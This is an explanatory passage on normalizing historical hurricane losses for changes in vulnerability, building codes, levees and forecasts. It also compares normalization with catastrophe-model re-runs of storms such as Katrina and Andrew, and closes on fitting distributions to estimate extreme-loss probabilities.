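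The Galveston hurricanes of 1900 and 1915 had similar tracks and nearly equal winds at landfall, at 120 and 115 knots. In the ICAT series, the 1900 storm is costlier, at $172 billion against $121 billion. Muller and colleagues reverse the order, with $53 billion for 1900 and $138 billion for 1915. The 1915 storm was larger, but much of the gap in their estimates arises because its radius of 25 nautical miles includes Harris County and the 1900 storm's radius of 15 does not. No aircraft measured either storm, so a ranking that depends on a 10-nautical-mile difference in radius deserves little trust.

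### How wide a range to attach

For a recent storm that did most of its damage near landfall, the normalized loss has the same percentage uncertainty as the base loss. Katrina's normalized loss is $234 billion, and applying the Hurricane Center's uncertainty range gives $182–272 billion. About 25 percent either way is a sensible default for such storms. The older way of counting damage gives a figure below this range, about $154 billion for Katrina.

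Older storms need a wider range. Published estimates of damage from the 1926 Miami hurricane, normalized to 2022, run from $178 billion to more than $260 billion. They don't allow for error in the original figure of $105 million, and there is no reason to think that people counted damage more accurately in 1926 than in 2005. Allowing 25 percent for that error widens the range to roughly $135–325 billion, or about $210 billion multiplied or divided by 1.6.

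Even that range is too narrow when the base loss and the county list cover different places. For Galveston in 1900, a careful user could say only that the normalized loss is probably between $50 billion and $200 billion, and should not rank the storm against others.

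## Changes in vulnerability: building codes, flood defences and warnings

A hurricane that destroyed 5 percent of a county's property in 1960 might destroy only 2 percent today, if the houses have stronger roofs and a levee keeps the sea out. The standard formulas would still apply the 5 percent rate.

### Adding a vulnerability factor

Correcting this takes one more ratio. Let *R* be the share of value that the storm would destroy in the reference year, divided by the share that it destroyed when it struck. The housing version becomes

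*L* = *D* × *I* × *V* × *H* × *R*

The standard formulas set *R* to 1. If newer buildings hold a share *s* of the exposed value and lose a fraction *c* of what older ones lose, then

*R* = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *c*

In the imaginary town, two thirds of the houses in 2020 were newer, and each lost half as much as an old one. *R* is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/3, and the normalized loss falls from $60 million to $40 million, which is what the 2020 hurricane cost.

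For example, a hurricane might have a normalized loss of $10 billion under the standard formula. If half of the housing stock, by value, meets a newer code, and houses built to that code lose 28 percent as much as the others, then *R* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.64, and the corrected loss is $6.4 billion.

That calculation assumes that wind did all the damage. If 30 percent of the original loss came from flooding, which stronger roofs do not prevent, *R* rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64, or about 0.75, and the corrected loss is $7.5 billion. The share *s* is measured by value, so if half of the houses are new and each is worth 50 percent more than an old one, *s* is 60 percent and the factor for wind damage falls to 0.57.

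*R* also depends on the storm's strength. Vessey and colleagues use a simple curve in which damage begins at 40 knots and an average building loses half its value at 140 knots. The studies they cite put this half-loss speed between 120 and 160 knots. On this curve, a building with a half-loss speed of 160 knots loses 37 percent as much as one with a half-loss speed of 120 knots in a 100-knot wind, but 60 percent as much in a 150-knot wind. A factor measured in moderate hurricanes will therefore probably overstate how much a code reduces the worst losses.

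### Florida's statewide code

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992, damaged about four times as many and put 11 insurers out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters. The damage also revealed that Florida's builders had used inadequate methods for decades. The state responded with the Florida Building Code, which became law in 2001 and applies to all new homes.

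*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) measured the effect using insurance payments from 2001 to 2010. The code covered only new homes, so storms in those years struck houses built both before and after it. The code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72 percent, hence the 28 percent in the example above. It saved $6 for every $1 it added to building costs and paid for itself in about eight years.

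The 72 percent figure is good evidence that the code works, but it is probably too high to use as a general value in a normalization because it is the top of the estimated range. Every house built under the code was also less than ten years old when the data ended, so some of the benefit may have come from having a new roof.

Insurance payments also overstate the fall in damage, because the homeowner pays a deductible on each loss. Suppose the deductible is $5,000, and a stronger house suffers $7,000 of damage where a weaker one would have suffered $15,000. The damage falls by 53 percent, but the insurer's payment falls by 80 percent, from $10,000 to $2,000. A factor based on insurance payments therefore suits a normalized insured loss better than a normalized economic loss.

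The International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* puts the further reduction from proper administration and enforcement at 15 to 25 percent, so two counties with the same code can have different values of *R*. It also cites a Federal Emergency Management Agency estimate that Florida avoids over $1 billion of losses a year across a million buildings, or about $1,000 per building. The council writes building codes, so it has an interest in these numbers being large.

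The factor *R* for an old storm has to cover every change in buildings since, including changes for the worse. For the Miami hurricane of 1926, the Florida result covers only part of that period, because it compares houses built to the new code with those of the late twentieth century. Suppose a third of the property value in Miami-Dade County met the new code in 2022, and the code reduced losses by the full 72 percent. Based on the code alone, *R* would be 0.76, and the normalized loss would fall from $178 billion to $135 billion. But if decades of poor building had made the typical house 20 percent easier to damage by the time the code arrived, *R* for the whole period since 1926 would be 0.91, and the loss would be $162 billion.

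### The Australian adjustment for cyclone standards

Australia's insurers use a normalization with a vulnerability factor. Cyclone Tracy destroyed Darwin at Christmas 1974, and the cyclone-prone parts of the country adopted stricter construction rules in 1974, 1975 or 1980, depending on the place. The Insurance Council of Australia's *New data shows historic catastrophes would have greater impact today* (2023) puts Tracy's insured loss at A$200 million originally, A$1.78 billion after adjusting for inflation and A$7.40 billion after normalization. *Historic catastrophes would have greater impact in 2023* (Libatique, 2023) reports that the modelling firm Risk Frontiers calculated the normalized figures and allowed for stricter building codes.

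The Australian method multiplies the insured loss by the growth in the number of dwellings in the affected towns and by the growth in the cost of a new dwelling. It then corrects for the difference in size between new and existing houses, and finally applies the code factor, which is 1 for every hazard except tropical cyclones. For a cyclone, the analysts first separate flood damage from wind damage, counting damage from wind-driven rain as wind damage. They then estimate how much less wind damage houses built under the new rules would suffer.

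Researchers from the same firm estimated that the new rules had reduced insured losses by about 67 percent, close to the upper figure for Florida. With an *R* of one third, Tracy's loss without the correction would have been about A$22 billion, three times the published figure. However, the method applies factors developed for houses to everything insured, including cars and commercial buildings, although houses account for only about half of the average loss. If everything else were as easy to damage as in 1974, *R* would be about 0.67 and the loss about A$15 billion. Many commercial buildings have presumably become stronger too, so the right loss is probably between the published figure and A$15 billion.

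Cyclone losses since 1966, normalized to 2017 with the code factor included, show a statistically significant decline. Without the factor, the early losses would be higher and the decline steeper, so stronger houses can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that, according to storm records, fewer cyclones have made landfall on much of Australia's east coast since the late nineteenth century.

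Recent cyclones in north Queensland led to A$3.83 billion in insurance claims despite stricter building rules. After examining these cyclones, the Insurance Council of Australia warned that losses would keep rising unless the design rules for new houses changed again.

### Seawalls and levees

A building code takes effect slowly, as new houses replace old ones, while a seawall protects every house behind it as soon as it is finished, but only against water up to a certain height.

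Galveston built its seawall between the hurricanes of 1900 and 1915, so only the damage reported in 1915 reflects the wall's protection. Normalizing the 1900 storm therefore requires a factor for the wall, but using the same factor for the 1915 storm would count the wall twice. The wall might not completely stop a repeat of the 1900 storm. A $31 billion federal plan for the Texas coast would raise the wall's crest to 21 feet and add a 14-foot barrier around the northeast of the island, which suggests that engineers consider the present defences too low.

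New Orleans is a bigger problem because its levees failed during Katrina, the costliest storm on record. The US Army Corps of Engineers has since rebuilt and strengthened them, and they held when Ida struck Louisiana in 2021. Katrina's normalized loss of $234 billion is still calculated as if they would fail again.

Suppose, for illustration, that levee failures caused half of Katrina's damage. If the new levees held, a repeat would cost $117 billion, less than the $178 billion for the Miami hurricane, and Katrina would no longer rank as the costliest storm. If the levees had a one in ten chance of failing, the average cost of a repeat would be about $129 billion. That average is reasonable for estimating long-run losses, but the actual cost would be either $117 billion or $234 billion. An insurer that held only enough capital for the average would be far short if the levees failed. This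 is less of a problem with building codes, because thousands of houses rarely all fail together.

### Warnings, and Martinez's explanation for smaller losses

A forecast gives people time to board up windows and move cars and boats. Martinez, an economist, estimates that improvements in hurricane forecasts since 1970 have prevented about $82 billion of damage in the United States. *Spiralling costs* (2020), a summary by his research group, Climate Econometrics, gives the period as 1970 to 2015 and puts the saving at $30–71 billion after deducting the cost of the forecasts. He also estimates that an extra error of about 25 miles in the forecast track adds as much as $9,000 of damage per affected household.

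A saving of $82 billion over 46 years is about $1.8 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the $17 billion that the 2018 update gives for average annual normalized damage. The saving should be larger for recent storms, since forecasts have kept improving. Ignoring it might therefore overstate the normalized losses of storms before 1970 by a tenth to a fifth. This is much less than the measured effect of building codes, as one would expect, because buildings can't be moved out of a storm's path. In Australia, the Black Saturday bushfires of 2009 caused enormous losses even though the weather forecasts had been nearly perfect.

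Martinez (2020), in *Improving Normalized Hurricane Damages*, replaces the 2018 update's economy-wide price index with an index of building costs, which he considers more relevant to hurricane damage. With this change, recent hurricanes cost considerably less than the worst ones of the early twentieth century. Climate Econometrics says the likely reasons are better buildings and seawalls, better forecasts, and luck, as recent hurricanes have missed large, vulnerable cities. Pielke, Collins and four colleagues (2020), who had all worked on the 2018 update, published a one-page response to Martinez, *Reply to*, in the same issue of *Nature Sustainability*.

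Martinez's result is open to doubt because a price index, used consistently, cancels out of the standard formula. Switching to building costs should therefore have left every normalized loss unchanged. His normalized losses did change, so he has probably counted part of the rise in building costs twice. If building costs rose 1 percent a year faster than other prices, and the difference entered the formula twice, the loss for a 1926 storm normalized to 2018 would be 2.5 times too high. Early storms would then look much worse than recent ones even if buildings and forecasts had never improved.

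Martinez's explanation is also in tension with his inference, from his higher figures, that extremely damaging seasons are more likely than the 2018 update suggests. The inference follows if recent hurricanes cost less because they happened to miss the big cities, since future ones could hit them, but not if seawalls and stronger houses limited the damage, because these would also reduce the damage from a repeat of the early storms. Without knowing how much each reason contributed, nobody can say how much the early storms should raise an estimate of future losses.

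### What makes places easier to damage

Several changes push *R* above 1, including the ageing of buildings. Roofs and concrete wear out, so in a town that builds little, the average house becomes weaker every year unless owners maintain their homes. For this reason, Vessey and colleagues use the average age of a county's buildings as one of their measures of vulnerability. According to the International Code Council, Miami-Dade County tightened its inspections of existing buildings after Champlain Towers South, a block of flats near Miami Beach, collapsed in 2021 without any storm.

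More expensive contents do not necessarily raise *R*, because the national wealth figures already include them. *R* rises only if a larger share of the value is kept where it is easily damaged. A flood does little damage to a bare concrete basement, but it can cause tens of thousands of dollars in losses if the basement has a heating system, a carpet and a home cinema.

Building in riskier places has a similar effect. Suppose the 2,000 newer houses in the imaginary town were as sturdy as the old ones but stood on the beach, where the storm destroyed 15 percent of their value instead of 10 percent. *R* would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.33, and the true cost of a repeat would be $80 million, compared with $60 million under the standard formula. These houses are exposed to a stronger hazard, not more vulnerable, but a formula applied to whole counties can't separate the two. Levees can add to this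 effect by encouraging councils to allow more building on low ground. The loss of natural defences seems to matter less so far. Recent loss of coastal wetlands added an estimated $430 million to the damage from Hurricane Irma, under 1 percent of the total.

### Does doubling the wealth double the loss?

Measuring each of these changes separately is hard, so some economists estimate their combined effect from the losses themselves. They estimate the elasticity of loss to wealth, which is the percentage by which losses rise when the exposed wealth rises by 1 percent. The standard formulas assume that it is exactly 1, which Botzen, Estrada and Tol call a flaw in *Methodological issues in natural disaster loss normalisation studies*. The elasticity could plausibly be lower because, as *Normalizing economic loss from natural disasters* points out, people and governments take more defensive measures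 as they grow richer.

*High-income does not protect against hurricane losses* (Geiger, Frieler and Levermann) tested the assumption on US hurricanes from 1963 to 2012. The paper estimated the population and total economic output (GDP) of the area where each storm's winds reached hurricane strength. It then fitted two kinds of model to the reported losses, each in eight versions that differed in the loss data they used and how they treated wind.

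The first kind used only total GDP and gave an average elasticity of 0.50, so doubling the GDP in a storm's path raised the loss by only about 41 percent. The second kind treated population and income per person separately and gave average elasticities of 0.41 for population and 2.29 for income. Doubling the population raised the loss by a third, while doubling income per person made it nearly five times as large. The paper suggests that richer people may underestimate the risk of building on the coast, expect insurers or the government to pay, or accept the risk because coastal land is so productive.

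These results have drastic consequences for a normalized loss. The table applies them to Hurricane Alicia, using its growth factors of 2.07 for real wealth per person and 1.87 for population, with the growth in wealth standing in for the growth in GDP or income:

| Assumption | Growth in loss beyond inflation | Normalized loss (2022) | Implied *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rises in proportion to wealth (standard formula) | 3.87 | $28.8 billion | 1 |
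| Elasticity of 0.50 for the total | 1.97 | $14.6 billion | 0.51 |
| Elasticities of 2.29 for income and 0.41 for population | 6.84 | $50.9 billion | 1.77 |

The same hurricanes can thus be used to support either halving the standard figure or nearly doubling it. The first kind of model explains 67–68 percent of the variation in losses in the ICAT series since 1980, and the second explains 68–70 percent. But under strong warming, the first projects that the median loss per hurricane, as a share of national GDP, will fall by 38 percent by 2100, while the second projects that it will almost triple.

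Rybski, Prahl and Kropp (2017), in *Comment on ‘High-income does not protect against hurricane losses’*, argued that the claim in the original paper's title rested on only one of two conflicting results. They said income per person varied only about fourfold across the data, too little to establish how losses depend on it, while population varied by a factor of around 10,000. They added that the models' estimates of some individual losses were off by a factor of more than 100.

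Geiger, Frieler and Levermann (2017), in *Reply to Comment on ‘High-income does not protect against hurricane losses’*, stood by the claim but conceded that statistics could not decide between the models. They preferred the one with separate effects for income and population because losses must depend on both, and a model that uses only GDP forces the two effects to be the same. This is a fair argument for estimating them separately, but it does little to show that 2.29 is the right number for income.

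There are good reasons to distrust that number. American incomes rose through most of the period, so the income elasticity also reflects any other cause of rising reported losses, such as fuller counting of flood damage or a change in hurricanes that the models' wind data missed. The population elasticity may be too low because the models count everyone within the area of hurricane-force winds, although most of the damage may occur in a small part of it. This makes population a noisy measure of what the storm hit, and such noise generally pulls an estimated elasticity towards zero.

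Comparing different storms is also an imperfect way to estimate how losses change as a place grows. A low population elasticity may mean that big cities have better defences than small towns, but a small town doesn't necessarily acquire those defences when it triples in size. None of these elasticities seems reliable enough to replace the standard assumption for a single storm, but they show that the assumption has little direct evidence behind it.

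### How an omitted change distorts a trend

Suppose that between 1970 and 2020 hurricanes changed so that a typical year's storms would do 1.5 times as much damage to the same buildings, while buildings became a third less vulnerable. The two changes cancel, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. If a typical year now costs $15 billion, normalization without the vulnerability factor *R* also gives $15 billion for a typical year around 1970, and the record looks flat. Setting *R* to 2/3 lowers the 1970 figure to $10 billion, and the increase in the hazard becomes visible. Critics of the finding that normalized US losses show no climate trend argue that falling vulnerability could have hidden one in this way.

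Conversely, rising vulnerability can make hurricanes seem to have become worse when they haven't. If the hazard stayed the same while ageing houses and beachfront building raised vulnerability by half, the standard formula would give $10 billion for 1970, compared with $15 billion now. Researchers can't distinguish this from a real change in the hazard using loss figures alone, so they need either a measured value of *R* or independent records of the storms.

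The timing of a change in vulnerability matters as well as its size. Florida's code affects only houses built since 2001. If it lowers the cost of a present-day repeat by 24 percent, the correction is the same for a storm in 1926 as for one in 1992. Omitting the correction makes both storms look too costly by the same proportion, so it can't hide or create a trend among storms before 2001. After that, losses seem to drop because the houses improved. A trend line fitted to the whole record since 1900 would spread that drop across all the years, and readers could easily mistake it for a slow decline in hurricanes.

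## Re-running past disasters in catastrophe models

A catastrophe model can estimate what a repeat of a past storm would cost without using the old damage total. The modeller applies the original winds and flooding to the buildings now in their path and adds up the damage. The calculation accounts directly for stronger roofs and new levees, so the modeller needs no separate vulnerability factor. Modellers treat earthquakes the same way, including the 1906 San Francisco earthquake.

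### The steps of a re-run

The modeller begins by reconstructing the storm's footprint, a map of the strongest wind and deepest water at each location. Instruments recorded much of this for recent hurricanes. For a storm in 1926, the modeller has to infer most of it from the track, the air pressure and the storm's size.

Modellers then lay the footprint over an exposure database, which lists the location, replacement value, construction type and age of today's buildings. Old entries quickly become misleading. In Claims Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025), Karen Clark, founder of the modelling firm Karen Clark & Company (KCC), describes newer American houses as having "three-car garages and five marble bathrooms".

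A damage function then gives the average share of value that each type of building loses at a given wind speed or water depth. According to the *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) from Verisk, one of the largest modelling firms, modellers derive these functions from both past insurance claims and the physics of how structures fail. Damage also depends heavily on the age of the roof and on how long the wind lasts, because hours of strong wind loosen fasteners that would survive a short gust.

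Finally, the modeller adds *demand surge*, the temporary rise in repair prices when thousands of owners need builders at once, and applies the terms of the insurance policies.

The imaginary town shows how these steps fit together. In 2020 it has 1,000 old houses and 2,000 newer ones, each worth $200,000. The example assumes demand surge adds 10 percent to repair costs and every house has insurance with a $4,000 deductible.

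| | Old houses | Newer houses |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average share of value lost | 10% | 5% |
| Average damage per house | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| With demand surge | $22,000 | $11,000 |
| After the deductible | $18,000 | $7,000 |
| Total paid by insurers | $18 million | $14 million |

If all houses of the same type suffer equal damage, the economic loss is $44 million and the insured loss is $32 million. But storms rarely damage houses so evenly. If half the houses of each type are undamaged and the other half suffer twice the average damage, the economic loss is still $44 million, but insurers pay $38 million because only half as many owners bear a deductible. Models therefore need a range of possible damage for each building as well as an average.

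Normalization gives $60 million for the same town. It needs only a base loss and a few publicly available growth ratios, while a re-run needs thousands of inputs, many of them proprietary. A re-run avoids the errors in an old damage report, but errors in its footprint or damage functions can be just as large.

### Demand surge

Labour shortages and delays after large catastrophes have raised losses by 20 to 30 percent or more, according to Verisk. In its models, this effect, called demand surge, adds about 10 percent to average annual insured losses worldwide. For US hurricanes it adds 13 percent on average but 23 percent for a storm with a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, because a bigger disaster puts more strain on the supply of builders. For inland floods and winter storms it adds only 2 percent.

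A normalized loss already includes some demand surge, because the original damage estimates were usually based on what repairs cost. The formula carries the same percentage forward. That percentage is too low if a repeat would strain builders more than the original did, as it might in a county that has grown much faster than the region supplying its workers.

A re-run can also overstate the loss by counting demand surge twice. This happens when a modeller fits the damage functions to claims from a large hurricane without first removing demand surge from them, then adds it again at the end.

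### How fast the exposure databases grow

Verisk publishes the average annual growth in the value of property in the countries it models. Its 2024 report gave 7.2 percent over the previous five years, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers average annual catastrophe losses reaches USD151bn* (2024). Verisk's *2025 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2025) gave 7.3 percent for 2020 to 2024, and the 2026 report gave 7.0 percent for 2021 to 2025. At 7 percent a year, exposure doubles in about ten years.

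Rising prices account for most of this growth, especially in North America:

| Region, 2021–2025 | Prices | New construction | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 6.0% | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| Europe | 5.4% | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| North America | 5.4% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Latin America | 3.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Asia | 2.5% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| All modelled countries | 4.2% | 2.8% | 7.0% |

These are averages across countries in local currency, and they leave out Lebanon, Turkey and Venezuela because of their extreme inflation.

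Verisk updates most of its databases each year with an index of the value of physical assets in each country. Between more detailed revisions, a re-run can therefore have the same weakness as normalization, because a national growth rate may not fit a particular stretch of coast. The measure of growth also matters. Houston's metropolitan area gained more people than any other in the United States in the latest year of data, but Verisk ranks it fifth by growth in residential property.

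Exposure growth explains only part of the rise in modelled losses. Verisk's average annual insured loss worldwide went from $87 billion in the 2021 edition to $171 billion in the 2026 edition. Five years of exposure growth at 7 percent a year would have raised it to about $122 billion. Most of the other $49 billion presumably comes from changes to the models, including new countries and hazards and revised estimates of how often disasters occur. Re-runs of the same storm done in different years can therefore produce different losses because the model changed.

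### Katrina with new levees

Swiss Re's *15 years after Katrina* (2020) describes a re-run that applied the hurricane's 2005 winds and storm surge to the property and flood defences of 2020. The modelled economic loss was more than $175 billion. By 2020, the government had spent $14.6 billion on new defences for New Orleans, designed to withstand a surge with a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, and the city had about a fifth fewer people than in 2000.

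The normalized loss for 2022 is $234 billion, which is $59 billion more. Muller and colleagues attribute the gap to growth in prices and wealth between 2020 and 2022, the new levees, and secondary uncertainty, but do not say how much each contributes.

The effect of the reference year is the easiest to estimate. The same growth in prices and wealth raised Katrina's normalized loss by a factor of 1.3 over the four years to 2022. If this growth was even, two years of it would raise Swiss Re's $175 billion to about $200 billion. The true figure is probably higher because inflation was highest in 2021 and 2022. If all the growth came in those two years, the figure would reach its upper limit of about $227 billion. The reference year therefore accounts for between $25 billion and $52 billion of the gap, a larger effect than the small one Muller and colleagues describe.

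This leaves between $7 billion and $34 billion for the levees, secondary uncertainty and everything else. *Secondary uncertainty* is the spread of losses that a single event could cause, while primary uncertainty concerns whether the event happens.

Part of this spread averages out. If the damage to each of 10,000 similar houses varies independently, with a standard deviation equal to its average, the standard deviation of the total is only 1 percent of the total. But if the model's wind speeds are slightly wrong for the whole city, or a levee fails, thousands of losses change together, and adding more houses does not average this out. Swiss Re found that raising Katrina's winds by 5 miles per hour, or the sea level by six inches, could increase the economic loss from $175 billion to $200 billion.

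A re-run usually gives an average over the possible outcomes, while a normalized loss starts from the outcome that occurred. During Katrina, the levees failed and about 80 percent of New Orleans flooded. Much of the secondary uncertainty is about whether the levees hold, so it can't be fully separated from the levee effect.

Choosing storms to study because they were expensive also creates a selection effect. The costliest storm on record probably became the costliest partly through bad luck, so its normalized loss is likely to be above the average for storms of its kind.

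The $175 billion may reflect little of the levees' effect. Katrina's original economic loss was about 3.0 times the privately insured loss ($160 billion against $54 billion, both in 2020 dollars), and in the re-run it is 2.9 times ($175 billion against $60 billion). Private insurers cover little flood damage, so levees that held should have reduced the economic loss much more than the privately insured loss. The nearly constant ratio suggests that Swiss Re may have estimated the economic loss by scaling up the insured loss. Alternatively, most of the modelled flooding may have been outside New Orleans, for example on the Mississippi coast.

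A later re-run gives a better idea of the effect. Swiss Re's *Hurricane Katrina* (2025) estimates that a repeat of the storm would cause close to $100 billion in insured losses in 2024 prices, compared with $105 billion for the original loss after inflation. The $105 billion matches the 2005 total of about $65 billion that includes federal flood insurance payments, so the comparison covers much of the damage that levees would prevent.

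If that $65 billion had grown in proportion to Katrina's normalized economic loss, it would have reached about $122 billion in 2022, and about $140 billion after two more years of growth at 7 percent. The re-run's loss is nearly 30 percent below that. Swiss Re attributes the lower loss mainly to the new flood defences, but also mentions stricter building codes and the weaker local economy. The levees could have substantially reduced the expected cost of a repeat, though probably by less than 30 percent.

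### Andrew on its own track and over Miami

Hurricane Andrew is a better test of agreement between the two methods because no single levee or seawall determined its cost. Several modellers have re-run it, and the table lists insured losses from AIR Worldwide (2017), a modelling firm owned by Verisk, and from the trade publications Business Insurance (2017), Insurance Post (*If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*) and Insurance Journal (*When Andrew Returns*, 2026).

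| Modeller | Published in | Same track | Farther north |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR Worldwide | AIR Worldwide, 2017 | $56 billion | Over $138 billion (8 miles) |
| Swiss Re | Business Insurance, 2017 | $50–60 billion | Not given |
| KCC | Insurance Post, undated | $50 billion | Over $200 billion (20 miles) |
| KCC | Insurance Journal, 2026 | $70 billion | Not given separately |
| Verisk and RMS | Insurance Journal, 2026 | About $100 billion | Not given separately |

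For 2026, Insurance Journal gives a single figure of over $200 billion for a direct hit on Miami. It describes this as a 50-mile shift, which must be a mistake or very loose wording, since central Miami is only about 20 miles north of where Andrew came ashore.

The estimates for the original track fit the normalized loss fairly well. Swiss Re's *Hurricane Andrew* puts the 1992 loss at $26.5 billion, of which insurers paid $15.5 billion, or 58 percent. The same share of the $125 billion normalized loss for 2022 is $73 billion, and growth of 7 percent a year brings it to about $96 billion in 2026. This is near the top of the modellers' range for that year, as expected, since normalization does not adjust for Florida's stricter building code.

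The modellers' estimates still differ by more than 40 percent, even for a single well-observed storm. Exposure growth alone could explain the increase in Verisk's figure, because $56 billion growing at 7 percent a year for nine years becomes $103 billion. But that growth rate comes from recent years of high inflation, so changes to the model may also have contributed.

Moving Andrew's track north also provides a rough check on loss estimates for the 1926 Miami hurricane. In the newspaper analysis that Willoughby and colleagues cite, the move multiplied Andrew's loss by 3.1. Applying this factor to the $121 billion normalized loss from Andrew's first landfall gives $375 billion for 2022.

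The 1926 hurricane had weaker winds than Andrew, at 125 knots compared with 145. On the damage curve that Vessey and colleagues use, this difference reduces damage by about 30 percent where the winds were strongest. Where Andrew's winds were 100 knots, the same percentage reduction in speed halves the damage. The estimate for a storm of 1926 strength is therefore around $190–270 billion. Allowing for the 1926 storm's greater width would raise this figure.

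Muller and colleagues give only $154 billion for the first landfall in 1926. The check supports the higher published estimates and adds to the suspicion that leaving out Broward County made the $154 billion figure too low. The check is weak, though, because it relies on a newspaper's calculation and on the houses of 1992, many of which were badly built.

### Testing models against past losses

Past losses can also serve as a test of the model. Collins and Lowe built their normalized series for this purpose. A user can compare the model's average annual loss with the normalized average, or check whether the modelled losses for individual storms are consistently too high or too low.

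Florida makes such tests a condition for using a model to set insurance rates. The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, and insurers may not adjust the models it accepts when using them in a rate filing. The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year, and its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains the current ones.

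One standard requires a model to reproduce known losses without bias, using claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens, whose claims the commission also selects for a separate comparison. The storms must include Irma, Michael and Ian, as well as Helene and Milton if data are available. Modellers compare actual and modelled losses as a share of insured value, broken down by categories such as construction type or county. They must use the model's own winds, so they can't improve the result by substituting a published wind map.

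Another standard covers loss costs, which are average annual losses, usually expressed per $1,000 of insured value. It requires the difference between historical and modelled statewide loss costs to be "reasonable" by statistical norms, but sets no numerical limit. The historical record is too short to support a strict limit. The commission's reference set has 75 Florida hurricane landfalls in 125 years, and 74 of those years had none.

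A simple calculation shows how little such a record can prove. If storms arrive at random and the standard deviation of their losses is *c* times the average, the standard error of the average annual loss, as a share of that average, is

√((1 + *c*²) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of storms. With 75 storms and *c* = 2, this is 26 percent. A model could be 40 percent too high or too low and still be within the usual 95 percent margin of error. The test can catch a gross error but can't show which of two competing models is right.

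By contrast, the commission requires the error from running too few simulations to be below 2.5 percent of the loss cost in each county. More computing time reduces that error but can't make up for the small number of real hurricanes on record.

The choice of historical storms can noticeably change a model's results. According to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025), Verisk's latest update raised average statewide loss costs by 8.1 percent. Most of the increase came from revising the historical storms and the catalogue of simulated ones.

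Outsiders can't fully check the results. The commission's specialists examine the models on site, but modellers can keep the comparison with Citizens' claims secret. In November 2025, five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology and statistics.

### Where the test becomes circular

Modellers fit damage functions to claims from major hurricanes, so a good match with those same losses is little evidence that a model is accurate. A new hurricane is a fairer test, provided the modeller finalizes the estimate before seeing the claims. Including Helene and Milton in Florida's standards provides this test only if modellers haven't adjusted their damage functions to fit those storms.

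The comparison of average losses can be circular in another way. The commission asks modellers to explain any difference between how their model calculates losses for historical storms and for simulated ones, which implies that the "historical" losses can also come from the model. Such a comparison can reveal whether the simulated storms resemble the real ones, but if the damage functions are 30 percent too high, both averages will be too high by the same proportion and will still agree.

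A normalized series may itself depend on a catastrophe model. The original Collins-Lowe calculation used one to divide each loss among counties that grew at different rates, so the modified version is a more independent test.

Verisk compares its modelled average annual loss of $171 billion with actual insured losses, which averaged $139 billion over the past five years and $134 billion over the past ten. It adjusts the actual losses for growth with the same index that it uses to update its exposure databases. If the index overstates growth, both the past losses and the modelled loss will be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Adjusting the past losses with an independent measure, such as the government's wealth series, would test the exposure data better. The comparison would still cover only ten years of losses, while the modelled average depends heavily on much rarer disasters.

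## From normalized losses to the probability of extreme losses

An insurer deciding how much capital to hold needs to know the probability of losses larger than almost any on record. Researchers estimate this probability by fitting a curve to normalized losses and extending it beyond the largest loss.

### Why raw losses give the wrong tail

Suppose the same hurricane strikes the same coast once a decade for a century, while exposure there doubles every decade. The latest storm costs $10 billion, the one before it $5 billion and the first only about $20 million. The raw record contains a single $10 billion loss in a hundred years, which suggests an annual chance of 1 percent. Normalization turns the record into ten losses of $10 billion each, which gives the correct annual chance at present exposure, 10 percent.

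Fitting one distribution to a set of losses assumes that they all come from the same distribution. This is plainly false for US hurricane losses that have not been normalized. In *Distributions and Trends of Death and Destruction from Hurricanes*, Willoughby (2012) found that inflation-adjusted damage doubled every 13.7 years between 1900 and 2008, a more than 200-fold increase. After normalization, the remaining trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

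### A count of storms and a loss for each

The usual model has two parts. A Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate, gives the number of storms in a year. A second, heavily skewed distribution gives the loss from each storm. If *λ* is the average number of storms a year and *p*(*x*) is the chance that a single storm costs more than *x*, then losses above *x* occur *λ* × *p*(*x*) times a year on average, and

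exceedance probability = 1 − e^(−*λp*(*x*))

Katz (2002), in *Stochastic Modeling of Hurricane Damage*, applied this model to the losses that Pielke and Landsea had normalized to 1995. After excluding storms with losses below $10 million, he had 129 storms in 71 years, or 1.8 a year. A Poisson distribution fitted the yearly counts well, and he modeled the losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. With his fitted values, each storm has a 7 percent chance of costing more than $10 billion, which gives an annual exceedance probability of about 12 percent.

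Annual damage varies much more because of the size of the losses than because of the number of storms. Katz attributed only about 17 percent of the variation to changes in the number of storms. Both the storm rate and the distribution of losses change from year to year. In El Niño years, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, there were 1.3 damaging storms a year with a median loss of $149 million. In La Niña years, when it is unusually cool, there were 2.2, with a median loss of $942 million. An exceedance probability calculated from the whole record is therefore a long-run average, and the probability in a particular year may be quite different.

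The lognormal fit was acceptable except perhaps for the very largest losses, where Katz saw some evidence of a heavier tail. Even the lognormal gives enough weight to very large losses to imply an average of about $4.8 billion per storm, while the 129 storms averaged $2.7 billion. Both averages could be right, because so much of the long-run average comes from storms too rare to appear in 71 years.

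### Lognormal or Pareto

The main alternative is a Pareto distribution, in which the frequency of losses above *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). Doubling *x* always divides the frequency by the same factor, 2^*α*. In a lognormal distribution this factor grows with *x*, so the Pareto tail is heavier at large enough losses.

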